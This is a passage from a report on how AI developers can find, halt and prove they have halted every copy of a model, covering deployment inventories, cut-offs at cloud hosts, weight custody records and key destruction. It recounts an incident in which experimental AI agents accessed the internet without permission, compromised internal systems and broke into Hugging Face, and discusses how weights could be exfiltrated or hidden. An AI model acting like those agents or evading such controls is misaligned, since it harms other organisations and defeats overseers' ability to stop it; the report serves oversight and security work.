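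Of these, 120 serve the developer's own app and API, and 60 are at partner hosts. The other 20 consist of 8 in dedicated customer environments, 2 on government networks, 6 inside the company and 4 with outside evaluators.

The most solid result is that finance found 20 deployments the engineers had missed and would have left running in a halt. To estimate how many deployments both teams missed, the developer can use a method from biology called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch are marked, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed.

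Here the finance list serves as the second catch. Of its 170 deployments, 150 (about 88 percent) also appear on the engineering list. If the engineers found 88 percent of all deployments, and that 88 percent is 180, then the total is

180 × 170 / 150 = 204.

That suggests there are four deployments that neither team found. But a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from about 201 to 212, so the number of unlisted deployments could be anywhere from one to twelve.

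*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula and sets out four conditions that also apply to deployments. Nothing may enter or leave the population between the two counts. Deaths meet this condition automatically, but deployments meet it only if both lists describe the same moment. The developer must also be able to match entries across the lists. If ten deployments appear under different names on the two lists, the developer will count 210 deployments with only 140 on both, and the estimate will rise to 219. Fingerprints help to prevent these missed matches.

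The third condition is that every member of the population has the same chance of being on a list. The French researchers checked this by comparing the deaths in their two sources by age, sex, season and place, and they made separate estimates where the sources differed. The fictional developer can do the same by type of deployment:

| Group | Known | Engineering list | Finance list | On both | Estimate |
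|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own app and API | 120 | 112 | 106 | 98 | 121 |
| Partner hosts | 60 | 53 | 50 | 43 | 62 |
| All others | 20 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 170 | 150 | 204 |

The separate estimates add up to 206, slightly more than the overall figure. About half of the missing deployments would be in the last group, which makes up only a tenth of the known deployments. The estimate for that group is rough because the numbers are so small, but the developer can use it to decide where to look first.

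The last condition, independence, causes the most trouble. Being on one list must not make a deployment more likely to be on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, gives an example of lists that fail this condition. When the police and the labor inspectorate hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears of it too, so the same case enters several registers. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate comes out too low. The same thing would happen if the finance team asked the engineers for help reading the invoices and so picked up 15 more deployments that the engineers already had. The finance list would grow to 185 and the overlap to 165, and the estimate would fall to 202.

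Two lists can also depend on each other when the teams that compile them never speak. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that this happens when some members of the population are less likely than others to appear on either list. Suppose the developer's researchers have started ten instances by hand on chips that the company owns. The engineers' list omits them because the deployment software did not launch them, and finance's list omits them because there is no invoice. The two lists still hold 180 and 170 entries with 150 in common, so the estimate is still 204. If the estimate is right about everything else, the true total is 214, and more careful arithmetic would not reveal the missing ten.

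According to the same paper, the estimate stays unbiased if differences in how easy things are to find affect only one of two otherwise independent lists. A developer should therefore choose a second source whose gaps have a different cause. For example, readings of power use in the company's own data centers might catch instances that staff started by hand. A third list also helps, because two lists alone can't be used to measure how far they depend on each other, as the French researchers found with the deaths of homeless people. The assumptions behind capture-recapture research are still hard to assess, a difficulty that Tassi, le Meur and colleagues (2023) singled out in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which reviewed nine such studies along with other checks on French health records.

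An auditor can also test the inventory directly by having a few harmless deployments started without telling the people who maintain it, then checking how many appear in it and how soon. This would expose a shared blind spot, provided the auditor had thought to include deployments of the kind being missed. The estimate of 204 is best treated as a reason to search for more deployments, and should not go into a developer's signed statement as the number that exist.

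### Copies inside the company

Internal deployments, which no outside customer pays for, are the most likely shared blind spot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts them with public products, which generate user reports, press coverage and outside research. Regulators can ask which internal systems exist, but they have no independent way to find out. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which overseers need information that they could compel only through oversight.

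California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. Neither law provides for independent verification of the summaries. New York will also have a register of developers, but it will not list their internal systems. Quarterly reports are also poorly suited to internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that, without release dates or outside customers to consider, staff can continually fine-tune, connect and split off these models, and that neither law defines which changes require an update before the next report.

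*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes fifteen questions that would fill some of the gap. They include what share of the company's internal inference goes to these models, how long the models usually run without a person steering them, and roughly how many employees have access. The question closest to halting is about planned responses to worrying behavior. A regulator assessing whether the company could halt every copy would also need to ask where the copies run, how many instances there are, and who can stop them.

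Developers can fairly object to publishing such details. The paper accepts that figures on internal computing could reveal a company's research strategy, and proposes publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. The case for secrecy is stronger for a deployment inventory, since a list of where every copy sits and who can switch it off would help a thief or a saboteur. A developer could reasonably publish totals by group and let an auditor see the entries. Giving an outsider such access is realistic. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Someone with similar access could look for unlisted copies.

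### What OpenAI knew, and when

Even an internal run that is on every list can do damage if nobody realizes it needs to be stopped. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the clearest case so far.

OpenAI began training an experimental model on May 7, according to the timeline Willison (2026) compiled from the company's August talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent accessing the internet when it was not allowed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

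An outage followed on July 4. The next day responders found that agents had compromised an internal system and took it offline. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication with one another. Tests of hacking ability resumed on July 7.

The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 after the company had stopped the attack, attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents running on a model the company could not identify. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to July 17, while Willison's timeline dates it to July 16.

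At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI security tool raised another alarm. Responders connected it with the hacking test and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, but they still saw no link with Hugging Face. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face about some of its users' passwords and access keys, which they had found during their investigation. Hugging Face told them that it had already replaced two of these after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded only then, a week after the intrusion had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

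On July 19, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alarm. They had considered stopping them 22 days earlier, on June 27, and decided against it. Nothing suggests that they lacked the means. A shutdown drill in late June might have gone perfectly without revealing the danger to an auditor, because the staff had failed to recognize that these runs needed stopping. A developer with an accurate inventory and a working way to stop every copy may still not know when it should use them.

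If the inventory lists the server names and outside accounts that each deployment uses, staff can search for them when another company reports an attack. Such an inventory could have helped when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, which had the name of an OpenAI server in its records. If the two companies had compared records then, they might have found the connection up to three or four days sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

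OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company is also building tools to find and halt test runs of a given type across the organization, and to end a run automatically if on-call staff do not respond quickly to an alarm. Automatic stopping would not have ended the run on June 27, because the staff did respond and let it continue.

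## Cutting off access for API and cloud customers

Once a developer has decided to stop a model and knows where the model runs, it can refuse customers' requests on its own service and then clear the model from the chips. If a partner hosts the model, the developer may need the partner's help to do either.

### Withdrawing a model from the developer's own service

A customer's program names the model it wants in every request, so staff can begin by disabling that name. New requests then get an error. The change leaves a timestamped entry in the developer's configuration records, and customers' systems log the errors independently. *Duo* (2026), an incident record from the software company GitLab dated June 13, 2026, describes what happened after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. Everyone who chose Fable 5 in GitLab's chat tool got an error, and error rates fell only after GitLab removed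 the model from its own services. Because Anthropic didn't write the record, it is good evidence that the name had stopped working, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had unloaded the instances.

Customers may also be able to reach the same model under another name. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If Anthropic had disabled only the Fable name, Mythos customers could still have used the model.

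Staff can also cancel keys, the long passwords that customers' programs send with their requests. A key usually works for every model the customer may use, so cancelling keys is better suited to shutting out one customer than to withdrawing one model. Each cancellation leaves a dated record, and later attempts to use the key appear in the request log as refusals. Neither record shows whether the customer has a second account.

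Developers now run agents for customers in sessions, and when a model is withdrawn, staff have to end the open sessions and cancel those that customers have scheduled for later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a session on that service can run unattended for six hours before somebody has to reauthenticate it, while sessions on Anthropic's own API have no such limit. Unless the service checks the model's name again at every step, a session that began before the withdrawal could continue for days. A session's event history shows when it ended, but not whether a program elsewhere is still carrying out the session's last instruction.

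Batch jobs can cause a similar delay. A customer submits thousands of requests in one file, and the service works through them when it has spare chips. If the service checks the model's name only when it accepts the file, a job submitted at eleven could start at three, even though staff disabled the name at noon. Cancelling the job leaves a record of its number, the time and how many requests it had completed. Many systems automatically resubmit work that ends early, so the record doesn't prove that the job will stay cancelled. A checker should look at the queue again an hour later.

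The developer may redirect requests to another model so that customers' products keep working. Its log should then show both the model the customer requested and the model that replied. Redirection makes outside testing harder because a request under the old name still gets an answer, so a successful withdrawal can look like a failure. A tester could also miss a failed withdrawal, because ordinary software labels each reply with a model name and could put the new name on output from the old weights. Customers can also program their own switch to a second model, as Anthropic advises on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and in that case only the customer has a record of the switch.

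Finally, staff unload the instances and turn off the software that would replace them. The best record is a count of the instances running from each weights file, showing that the count falls to zero and stays there. Power readings are less useful because the operator will probably load another model onto the same chips within minutes. A count for this service does not cover instances used in research or run by a partner host.

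A log of requests from all customers would show a checker when the model last replied successfully. On Claude Platform on AWS, according to Anthropic, customers' administrators can see the time, model, length and status of each of their requests, but not its text. Each reply on that service also carries one ID from Anthropic and another from AWS, so a checker can compare Anthropic's log with records that Anthropic doesn't control. AWS's logging tool records inference requests only if the customer turns that on and pays for it, so the checker needs to find customers who did so before the halt. Billing data can mislead because spending figures can lag by about two hours and may still be rising after the model has stopped.

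### Who holds the switch at partner hosts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs inference, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which is "operated by Anthropic" (AWS, 2026). AWS checks Claude Platform customers' credentials and bills them, but their requests may go to Anthropic's main cloud outside AWS.

Both companies can therefore cut off customers of Claude Platform on AWS. AWS can refuse their credentials, and Anthropic can refuse their requests and unload the model instances that serve them. Anthropic keeps separate computing capacity for this service, so unloading the model from the chips behind its own API would leave the copies on this service running.

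On Bedrock, AWS has to do both. It runs each provider's models in accounts that the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe Bedrock as hosted and managed by AWS and state that Anthropic's technology does not give Anthropic access to customers' instances there, so Anthropic has to ask AWS to halt a model on Bedrock.

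Anthropic would also have trouble seeing whether AWS had complied. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to send their prompts and the model's replies to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days. With that data, Anthropic could have seen whether the traffic had stopped. AWS has since changed the arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* calls the old setting a legacy one and states that AWS does not share customers' content with model providers. AWS now keeps the data itself for up to 30 days and may carry out the human review that Anthropic requires.

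Anthropic receives no prompts or replies from Bedrock even when the model is running, so their absence is not evidence of a halt. Usage totals would help a little. If they fell to zero, customers had probably stopped getting replies, but instances could still be loaded or serving the host's own staff. Anthropic received usage totals for each customer, without the content, under its 2024 terms for Google's cloud. AWS's policy on sharing content does not settle whether Anthropic gets such totals from Bedrock, so a checker should ask. Either way, only AWS can show that it has unloaded the instances.

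For each region, AWS should report the time of the last output, the number of instances before and after the halt, and the fingerprint of the weights file they had loaded. Customers can check part of this themselves, because Bedrock's newer interface lists each model as "available" or "unavailable" and can give a reason. Bedrock also lists a model as unavailable to customers whose data-retention setting is too strict for it, so a tester should check any reason given and confirm beforehand that the account could use the model.

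Google Cloud has a similar pair of services, called "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the first and sets its own retirement dates for the models there, which can differ from Anthropic's. A model that Anthropic retires from its own API may therefore remain in service at Google. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the second as running on Google's machines with Google's billing. Its name implies that Anthropic operates the instances, but a checker should get that confirmed in writing. Google appears to have cut off Fable 5 during the June withdrawal, since a later Google Cloud forum post said it would be "returning soon".

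Anthropic would have more evidence of its own about a halt on Google's cloud than about one on AWS. Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's cloud must allow Google to share their prompts and replies with Anthropic, according to Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which also covers other companies' models. Anthropic could therefore notice if traffic continued after Google reported a stop, but it would still need Google to confirm that no idle instances remained.

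Anthropic operates inference for its own models on Microsoft Foundry. Customers can choose instances on Microsoft's Azure machines or on Anthropic's own, but the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft provides sign-in, billing and API management, Rajeswari (2026) explained on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft also operates inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic can unload its models from Foundry without Microsoft's help, while OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to unload its models from Azure.

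| Service | Who operates inference | Who handles sign-in and billing | What the developer sees of customers' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or replies |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | All requests |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Prompts and replies for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with possible exemptions |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic, judging by the name | Google | Probably all requests |
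| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft | All requests |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Data stays within Azure |

### What a contract with a host would need

If a host operates the instances, the developer's claim that it can halt them can be no stronger than its agreement with the host. A usable clause might read: "Within 60 minutes of a call from the developer's duty officer, the host will refuse all requests to the named models and unload every instance in every region. The host will answer its emergency line at all hours, send signed confirmation for each region, and let the developer test this procedure twice a year."

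The contract should require the host to stop the model unconditionally on request and raise any objections afterwards. Otherwise, the host will want to discuss the instruction first, because stopping the model loses it revenue and breaks promises to its own customers. The host also needs a way to confirm who is calling, so that nobody can trigger a stop with a forged request. The time limit should run from the call to the model's last output.

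An emergency contact can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a phone number that no one answers on Sundays. The developer should occasionally call the number without warning.

Confirmation for each region matters because hosts run some regions separately. AWS, for example, runs GovCloud, a separate cloud for US government agencies and regulated industries, and offers Fable 5.1 there through Bedrock (AWS, 2026). A message from headquarters that the model is "off" might not cover GovCloud.

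The contract should require the host to unload the model, not just block access to it, because a block is easy to undo. A host that expects to resume service within days would rather keep the model loaded, and a single mistaken setting could then make it available again. The contract would need a separate clause to make the host delete its stored copies of the weights.

Hosts will probably object most to giving the developer a right to test the shutdown, since every test interrupts paying customers. The developer and the host could agree to practise on an older model with little traffic. That would test the phone line, the permissions and the scripts, but not the much larger job of unloading a popular model.

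The public customer terms for these services do not require the host to stop a model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms and that changes to them may affect customers' use of its models. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if the law forbids it to provide the service, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google store and review prompts but does not provide for halting a model. A host's duty to stop a model belongs in its agreement with the developer, however, so a checker should ask for that agreement, with the prices removed if necessary.

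Developers have some power to set conditions for the companies that host their models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company's retention and safety-review rules for its most capable models apply on every platform that offers them. AWS carries out human review because some providers require it. A developer that can obtain those terms could plausibly obtain a tested stop too, especially if it asks before the host begins selling the model.

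### Cutting off everyone or only some users

The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone, which went well beyond what the order required but was much easier to carry out and to prove than cutting off only foreign nationals.

A developer knows much more about its accounts than about the people who use them. A company may share one API key among 5,000 employees, or build the key into a program that runs unattended overnight. When a programmer reaches Claude through another company's product, Anthropic may see only that company's account. GitHub, which offers Claude in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended Fable 5 in all Copilot products on June 12 (GitHub, 2026). To cut off only foreign nationals, GitHub would have had to find out every Copilot user's nationality.

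Location is a poor substitute for citizenship. An internet address may show roughly where a request came from, but the order covered a French citizen in Ohio and not an American in Paris. The geographic settings on Claude Platform on AWS do not help either, because they determine which data centers process a request, regardless of who sent it.

Even a good identity check would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a model has a million users, 200,000 of whom are barred, and a check classifies 98 percent of each group correctly. It would let 4,000 barred users through and shut out 16,000 permitted ones. A regulator that required complete exclusion would not accept 4,000 barred users getting through, and a developer with a few hours to comply could not design a better check in time.

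Total withdrawal is also easier to test than cutting off only some users, because a single successful request from anyone disproves it. When only some users are cut off, a successful request shows a failure only if it came from one of them, so testers would need volunteers whose status they had already confirmed. They would also have to try every way those people might reach the model, including through an employer's software.

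Selective cut-off works best when the developer has checked its customers beforehand. Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, so Anthropic knew which organizations had access, though not necessarily the nationality of each employee. Selective cut-off is also the sensible response to a single abusive account, and Google reserves the right to suspend abusive customers. Extending identity checks to everyone would make future orders to cut off only some users easier to follow, but it would mean collecting sensitive documents from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

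Cutting off some users never halts a model, because its instances keep running for everyone else. A developer should therefore establish that it can withdraw the model from everyone before it works on controls that cut off only some users. If those controls fail, it can still withdraw the model entirely.

### How a cut-off can fail

Engineers can miss a region when they block access to a model. Bedrock's data-retention setting, for example, applies only to the region where the customer sets it. If a host's blocks work the same way, engineers have to repeat them in every region. The host's own request counts would reveal a missed region immediately, because successful requests would continue there while falling to zero elsewhere.

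Outside testers could easily overlook a region where the model is still available. Google's global endpoint, the address to which customers send requests, passes each request to any region with spare capacity. Google serves newer Claude models only through this endpoint and two others, one covering the United States and one covering the European Union, so a tester cannot check one region at a time. Suppose Google had failed to withdraw the model from one region out of 20, and requests were distributed among all 20 at random. Ten test requests would all fail about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), which would make the withdrawal look complete. The tester would need to send 59 requests for a 95 percent chance of reaching the missed region at least once.

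Staff can also miss requests that use old or unusual model names. Developers often keep several names for one version, and cloud companies may add their own. On Foundry, customers can name a deployment themselves, and a search for "claude-opus-5-5" would not find one called "my-claude-deployment". The log for the official name would show no successful requests even if the log for the weights file still showed some, so staff should count requests by the file's fingerprint. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to the suspended models.

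Resellers are mainly a problem when a developer cuts off only certain users, who may buy access again through a company that doesn't check them. If the developer unloads every instance, a reseller's customers lose access too. A sudden rise in a reseller's traffic just as the barred accounts' traffic stops would be a warning sign. Google requires partners that resell its designated advanced models to put equivalent safety terms in their own contracts with certain customers, and to give Google the right to enforce them. Anthropic bars some resellers altogether, and Google customers who are billed through one cannot enable Claude, according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*. These rules reduce the number of unknown buyers, but the developer still depends on each permitted reseller to know its customers.

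Temporary credentials can keep working after staff have cancelled the permission behind them. Customers on Claude Platform on AWS can create keys that last up to 12 hours, and Microsoft's sign-in tokens typically expire after one hour. If a system checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired, a 12-hour token issued at 11:59 a.m. would still work at 11 p.m., even if staff had revoked the user's access at noon. The log would show successful requests tailing off until the last token expired. A test the next morning would find nothing wrong, so testers should obtain a token just before the cut-off and try it just afterwards. They should also try it on a model that remains in service, because if staff have disabled the withdrawn model's name, requests to that model will fail even with a valid token.

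## Keeping records of where the weights are

After a developer has refused all requests and unloaded every instance, the weights are still in storage, and somebody could load them again. A custody record logs where each copy of the weights has been, who could reach it, and every transfer and deletion. Because the record covers the whole life of each file, an auditor can use it to find copies missing from the deployment inventory, which describes only a single moment.

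### What the record contains

The sample below follows the fictional version 3.1 from the inventory, which a partner host runs in Frankfurt and Dublin.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Place | Who asked; who approved | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 02:10 | Training run saves the file | Developer's main store | Automatic | K1 |
| March 9, 14:30 | Copy sent to the host | Main store to Frankfurt | Release engineer; security officer | K2 |
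| March 9, 15:05 | Fingerprint checked on arrival | Frankfurt | Host's engineer | K2 |
| March 12, 08:00 | Weights decrypted and loaded on chips | Frankfurt | Automatic | K2 |
| November 30, 16:40 | Old backup deleted | Developer's second store | Storage engineer; security officer | K1 |

Each entry should also give the file's fingerprint. Encryption changes the whole file, so the same weights encrypted with two different keys have unrelated fingerprints. The record therefore needs a fingerprint from before encryption, so that an auditor can tell when two encrypted files hold the same model. It also needs one from after encryption, so that an auditor who finds an encrypted file on a forgotten disk can match it to an entry.

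Decryption entries matter most, because anyone who holds decrypted weights can copy them without requesting another key. The record also has to cover checkpoints, converted files, backups and any drives that staff carry between buildings.

To show who could reach a copy, the developer has to list automated accounts as well as people. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (permission held all the time) to systems that contain weights or customer data. Any such account could be used to make an unrecorded copy, so a shorter list leaves an auditor fewer people and programs to ask about.

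### Making the record hard to falsify

If staff type the entries by hand, the record will omit whatever they forget or want to hide. The record is more reliable if a step that nobody can skip creates the entries automatically, and encryption can provide such a step.

Companies can keep a master encryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed never to release it. Usually, each weights file has its own key, which the master key encrypts. To load the weights, a server sends the encrypted file key to the module. The module checks that the server has permission, decrypts the file key, returns it and logs the request. An auditor can compare the module's log with the serving software's record of instances started. If the software started 600 instances in a week and the module logged only 590 requests, either some servers had kept a file key from an earlier request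 or somebody was loading an unencrypted copy.

Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one dishonest or deceived employee to take a copy of the weights. Anthropic described its system in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, a tier of safeguards for its more dangerous models. An employee who needs access to weights uses a physical security key, gives a written reason and gets another person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Each request leaves a record of two names, a reason and an end time.

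A record that two people approved a request for the weights doesn't prove that both thought about it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a similar problem with its coding tool, which asks employees to approve many of its commands before running them. The employees' review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless. People who approve fifty routine requests for weights a week may become just as careless. An auditor could test this by submitting a few requests with poor reasons and counting the refusals.

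Requiring two people to approve an action can also slow the response to an emergency. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable governments, repeats advice from the US standards agency NIST that organizations consider the risk of dual approval where public safety requires an immediate response. A developer should therefore require two people to copy, decrypt or delete weights, but let one person stop the model.

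The log also needs protection from later editing. Giving an auditor a weekly fingerprint works here as it does for the inventory, and the software can also chain the entries by including in each one the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody changes the entry for March 9, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and the result would not match the fingerprints the auditor already holds. Chaining protects an entry from the moment the software writes it, but it doesn't reveal entries that were false when written or copies that were never logged.

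### How fast the weights can leave

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that the largest open models take up about a terabyte. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, can move it in about 13 minutes. A security team that needs half an hour to respond to an alarm would be too late to stop the transfer.

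Anthropic's model weights take up several terabytes, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, to give its team time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes just over nine days to send. However, the limit cannot be lower than the traffic the company needs to send. If a service produces 100,000 words of replies per second, at about six bytes each, it sends 600 kilobytes per second. A thief who could disguise weights as replies at that rate would need about 19 days to take a terabyte of weights, or less than five if he first compressed them to a quarter of their size. Tight limits are therefore more practical around storage and research systems than around a busy public service.

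Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary in 2025. It reported that setting them had forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems, which a custody record also needs to show. By August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so an auditor can start from the list of permitted exceptions instead of searching millions of transfers for a suspicious one.

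Network limits don't apply to weights carried on a physical drive. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to move large files on encrypted physical media, because the permitted network connection would be too slow. Each drive would then need its own entries in the records, from the first time data is written to it until it is destroyed.

### What destroying a key achieves

Deleting a file often only marks its disk space as free, and storage systems usually hold several replicas and backups. If the weights are encrypted, destroying the key can be faster and more thorough. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try, so once the key is gone, every copy that depends on it is unreadable, including backups nobody can find and encrypted files a thief has already taken.

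Destroying a key makes encrypted weights unusable only if no copy of the key remains. Companies back up their keys so that they don't lose data if the module holding a key breaks, and a server may have kept a file key in its memory. A module can produce a signed record that it destroyed a key, and an auditor can watch an attempt to load an encrypted copy fail. Both show that this module no longer supplies the key, but the auditor still needs a list of the backup modules and the same evidence from each.

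Destroying a key prevents new instances from loading, but it does not stop instances that are already running, because the weights in the chips' memory have been decrypted. A developer that wants to keep the model can disable the key instead of destroying it. In a halt, staff disable the key and then unload the instances. Software that tries to restart the model gets an encrypted file it can't read.

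Decrypted copies are the main weakness. Suppose an engineer decrypted version 3.1 in April to trace a fault and saved it to a spare disk, at a time when the company logged decryptions only on its serving systems. If the company destroys K1 and K2 and all their backups in December, the encrypted copies become useless, but the copy on the spare disk still runs. The custody record doesn't list that copy, even though every entry in the record is accurate. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem in July 2026. It announced that it had encrypted a research prototype, and the next day it found another checkpoint from the same family.

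### The case that nobody can verify a deletion

Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a model and others know it exists, it may be infeasible to prove to other governments that every copy is gone, even if that is true. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Weights are easy to copy, and ordinary training makes many copies because it spreads the weights across many chips and saves checkpoints throughout. A complete, tamper-proof log of training would help, but someone could still extract the weights without creating a log entry by using a side channel. This involves measuring something like a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out the data inside it. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider because it has the chips. A copy may also have left before monitoring began.

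A hidden copy would also need little hardware to run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a small cluster. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. If someone trains one anyway, he thinks governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for weights leaving the developer.

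The side-channel step is the least developed part of Barnett's argument. He cites research on such attacks but does not estimate how long it would take to extract a terabyte this way, and capturing a trillion weights is a much bigger job than capturing a few secret numbers. His conclusion does not depend on this step, because the engineer could keep a copy on a spare disk without any special equipment, and that copy would make a claim of complete deletion false.

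How much this matters depends on whom the checker distrusts. Barnett is writing about rival states that expect one another to cheat. A regulator who mainly fears that a company has lost track of some files can learn a lot from a good custody record. If the regulator suspects the company of hiding a copy, the company's own record is poor evidence. People may be a better source, because somebody usually knows about a hidden copy and may be willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for checking many kinds of claims about AI development.

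### Attested chips, locked weights and fewer places

One proposed remedy is hardware attestation, in which the chips themselves report what they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with that key. A remote checker can verify the signature without trusting the company that owns the machine. If the software also fingerprints the weights, the checker can tell which model is on the chip.

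Chips with some of these features are already on sale. Scher and Thiergart describe NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which could let two parties run only code that both have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Thiergart and colleagues report that the protections for memory and code on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor in the same machine, and that chipmakers do not promise that commercial chips will resist physical attacks. The risk of physical attack is serious here because a developer that wanted to keep a secret copy would have the chips in its own building. Current designs also cannot stop someone from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data.

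Even perfect attestation covers only the chips that a checker queries. It can establish that a certain machine is running version 3.1, or that the machine has loaded something else. It cannot reveal a copy of the weights on a disk in a cupboard, because the disk has no chip to query.

Locking the weights to approved chips would solve the problem of the disk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that would encrypt the weights during training and encrypt anything that leaves the chip. Only approved chips could decrypt the weights, and an outside body would control the keys. The engineer could not have made a usable copy in April, because no decrypted weights would have left the chips. Destroying the keys would then disable every stored copy, known or unknown. This is the best answer to Barnett's argument if side-channel attacks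 fail.

This technology is still a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it needed one to five years of research, and it would require changes to the chips. It could not protect a model whose weights had already existed in decrypted form. They also acknowledge that it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model on its own approved chips. A related idea is to design a model that works only on particular hardware, so that a leaked file would be little use elsewhere. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave this idea their lowest readiness grade, which they reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

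Scher and Thiergart discuss making the locks hard to break by sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises the chip. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote that such devices were not yet available and that nobody could be sure when they would be.

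The most conventional remedy is to store the weights in fewer places. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose confining the most sensitive weights to "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The wider network around the enclaves would have no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could open an interactive programming session there, so an engineer tracing a fault could not easily save the weights to a spare disk. They acknowledge that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

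The enclaves would suit a model that a company trains and uses internally, which is the draft's main purpose. A model sold through several clouds has to be in many buildings, some owned by other companies. Its developer can still reduce the number of spare copies and old backups.

| Remedy | Status in late 2026 | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | On sale in limited form; versions that resist physical attack are proposals | What a particular chip is running | Stored files, and chips that nobody checks |
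| Weights locked to approved chips | Proposal | That copies elsewhere are unusable | Misuse by the developer on approved chips; models trained earlier |
| Storage in few places | Partly in use; sealed single-building enclaves are a proposal | A short list of places to search | Copies made before the rule or in breach of it |

### How well developers guard weights now

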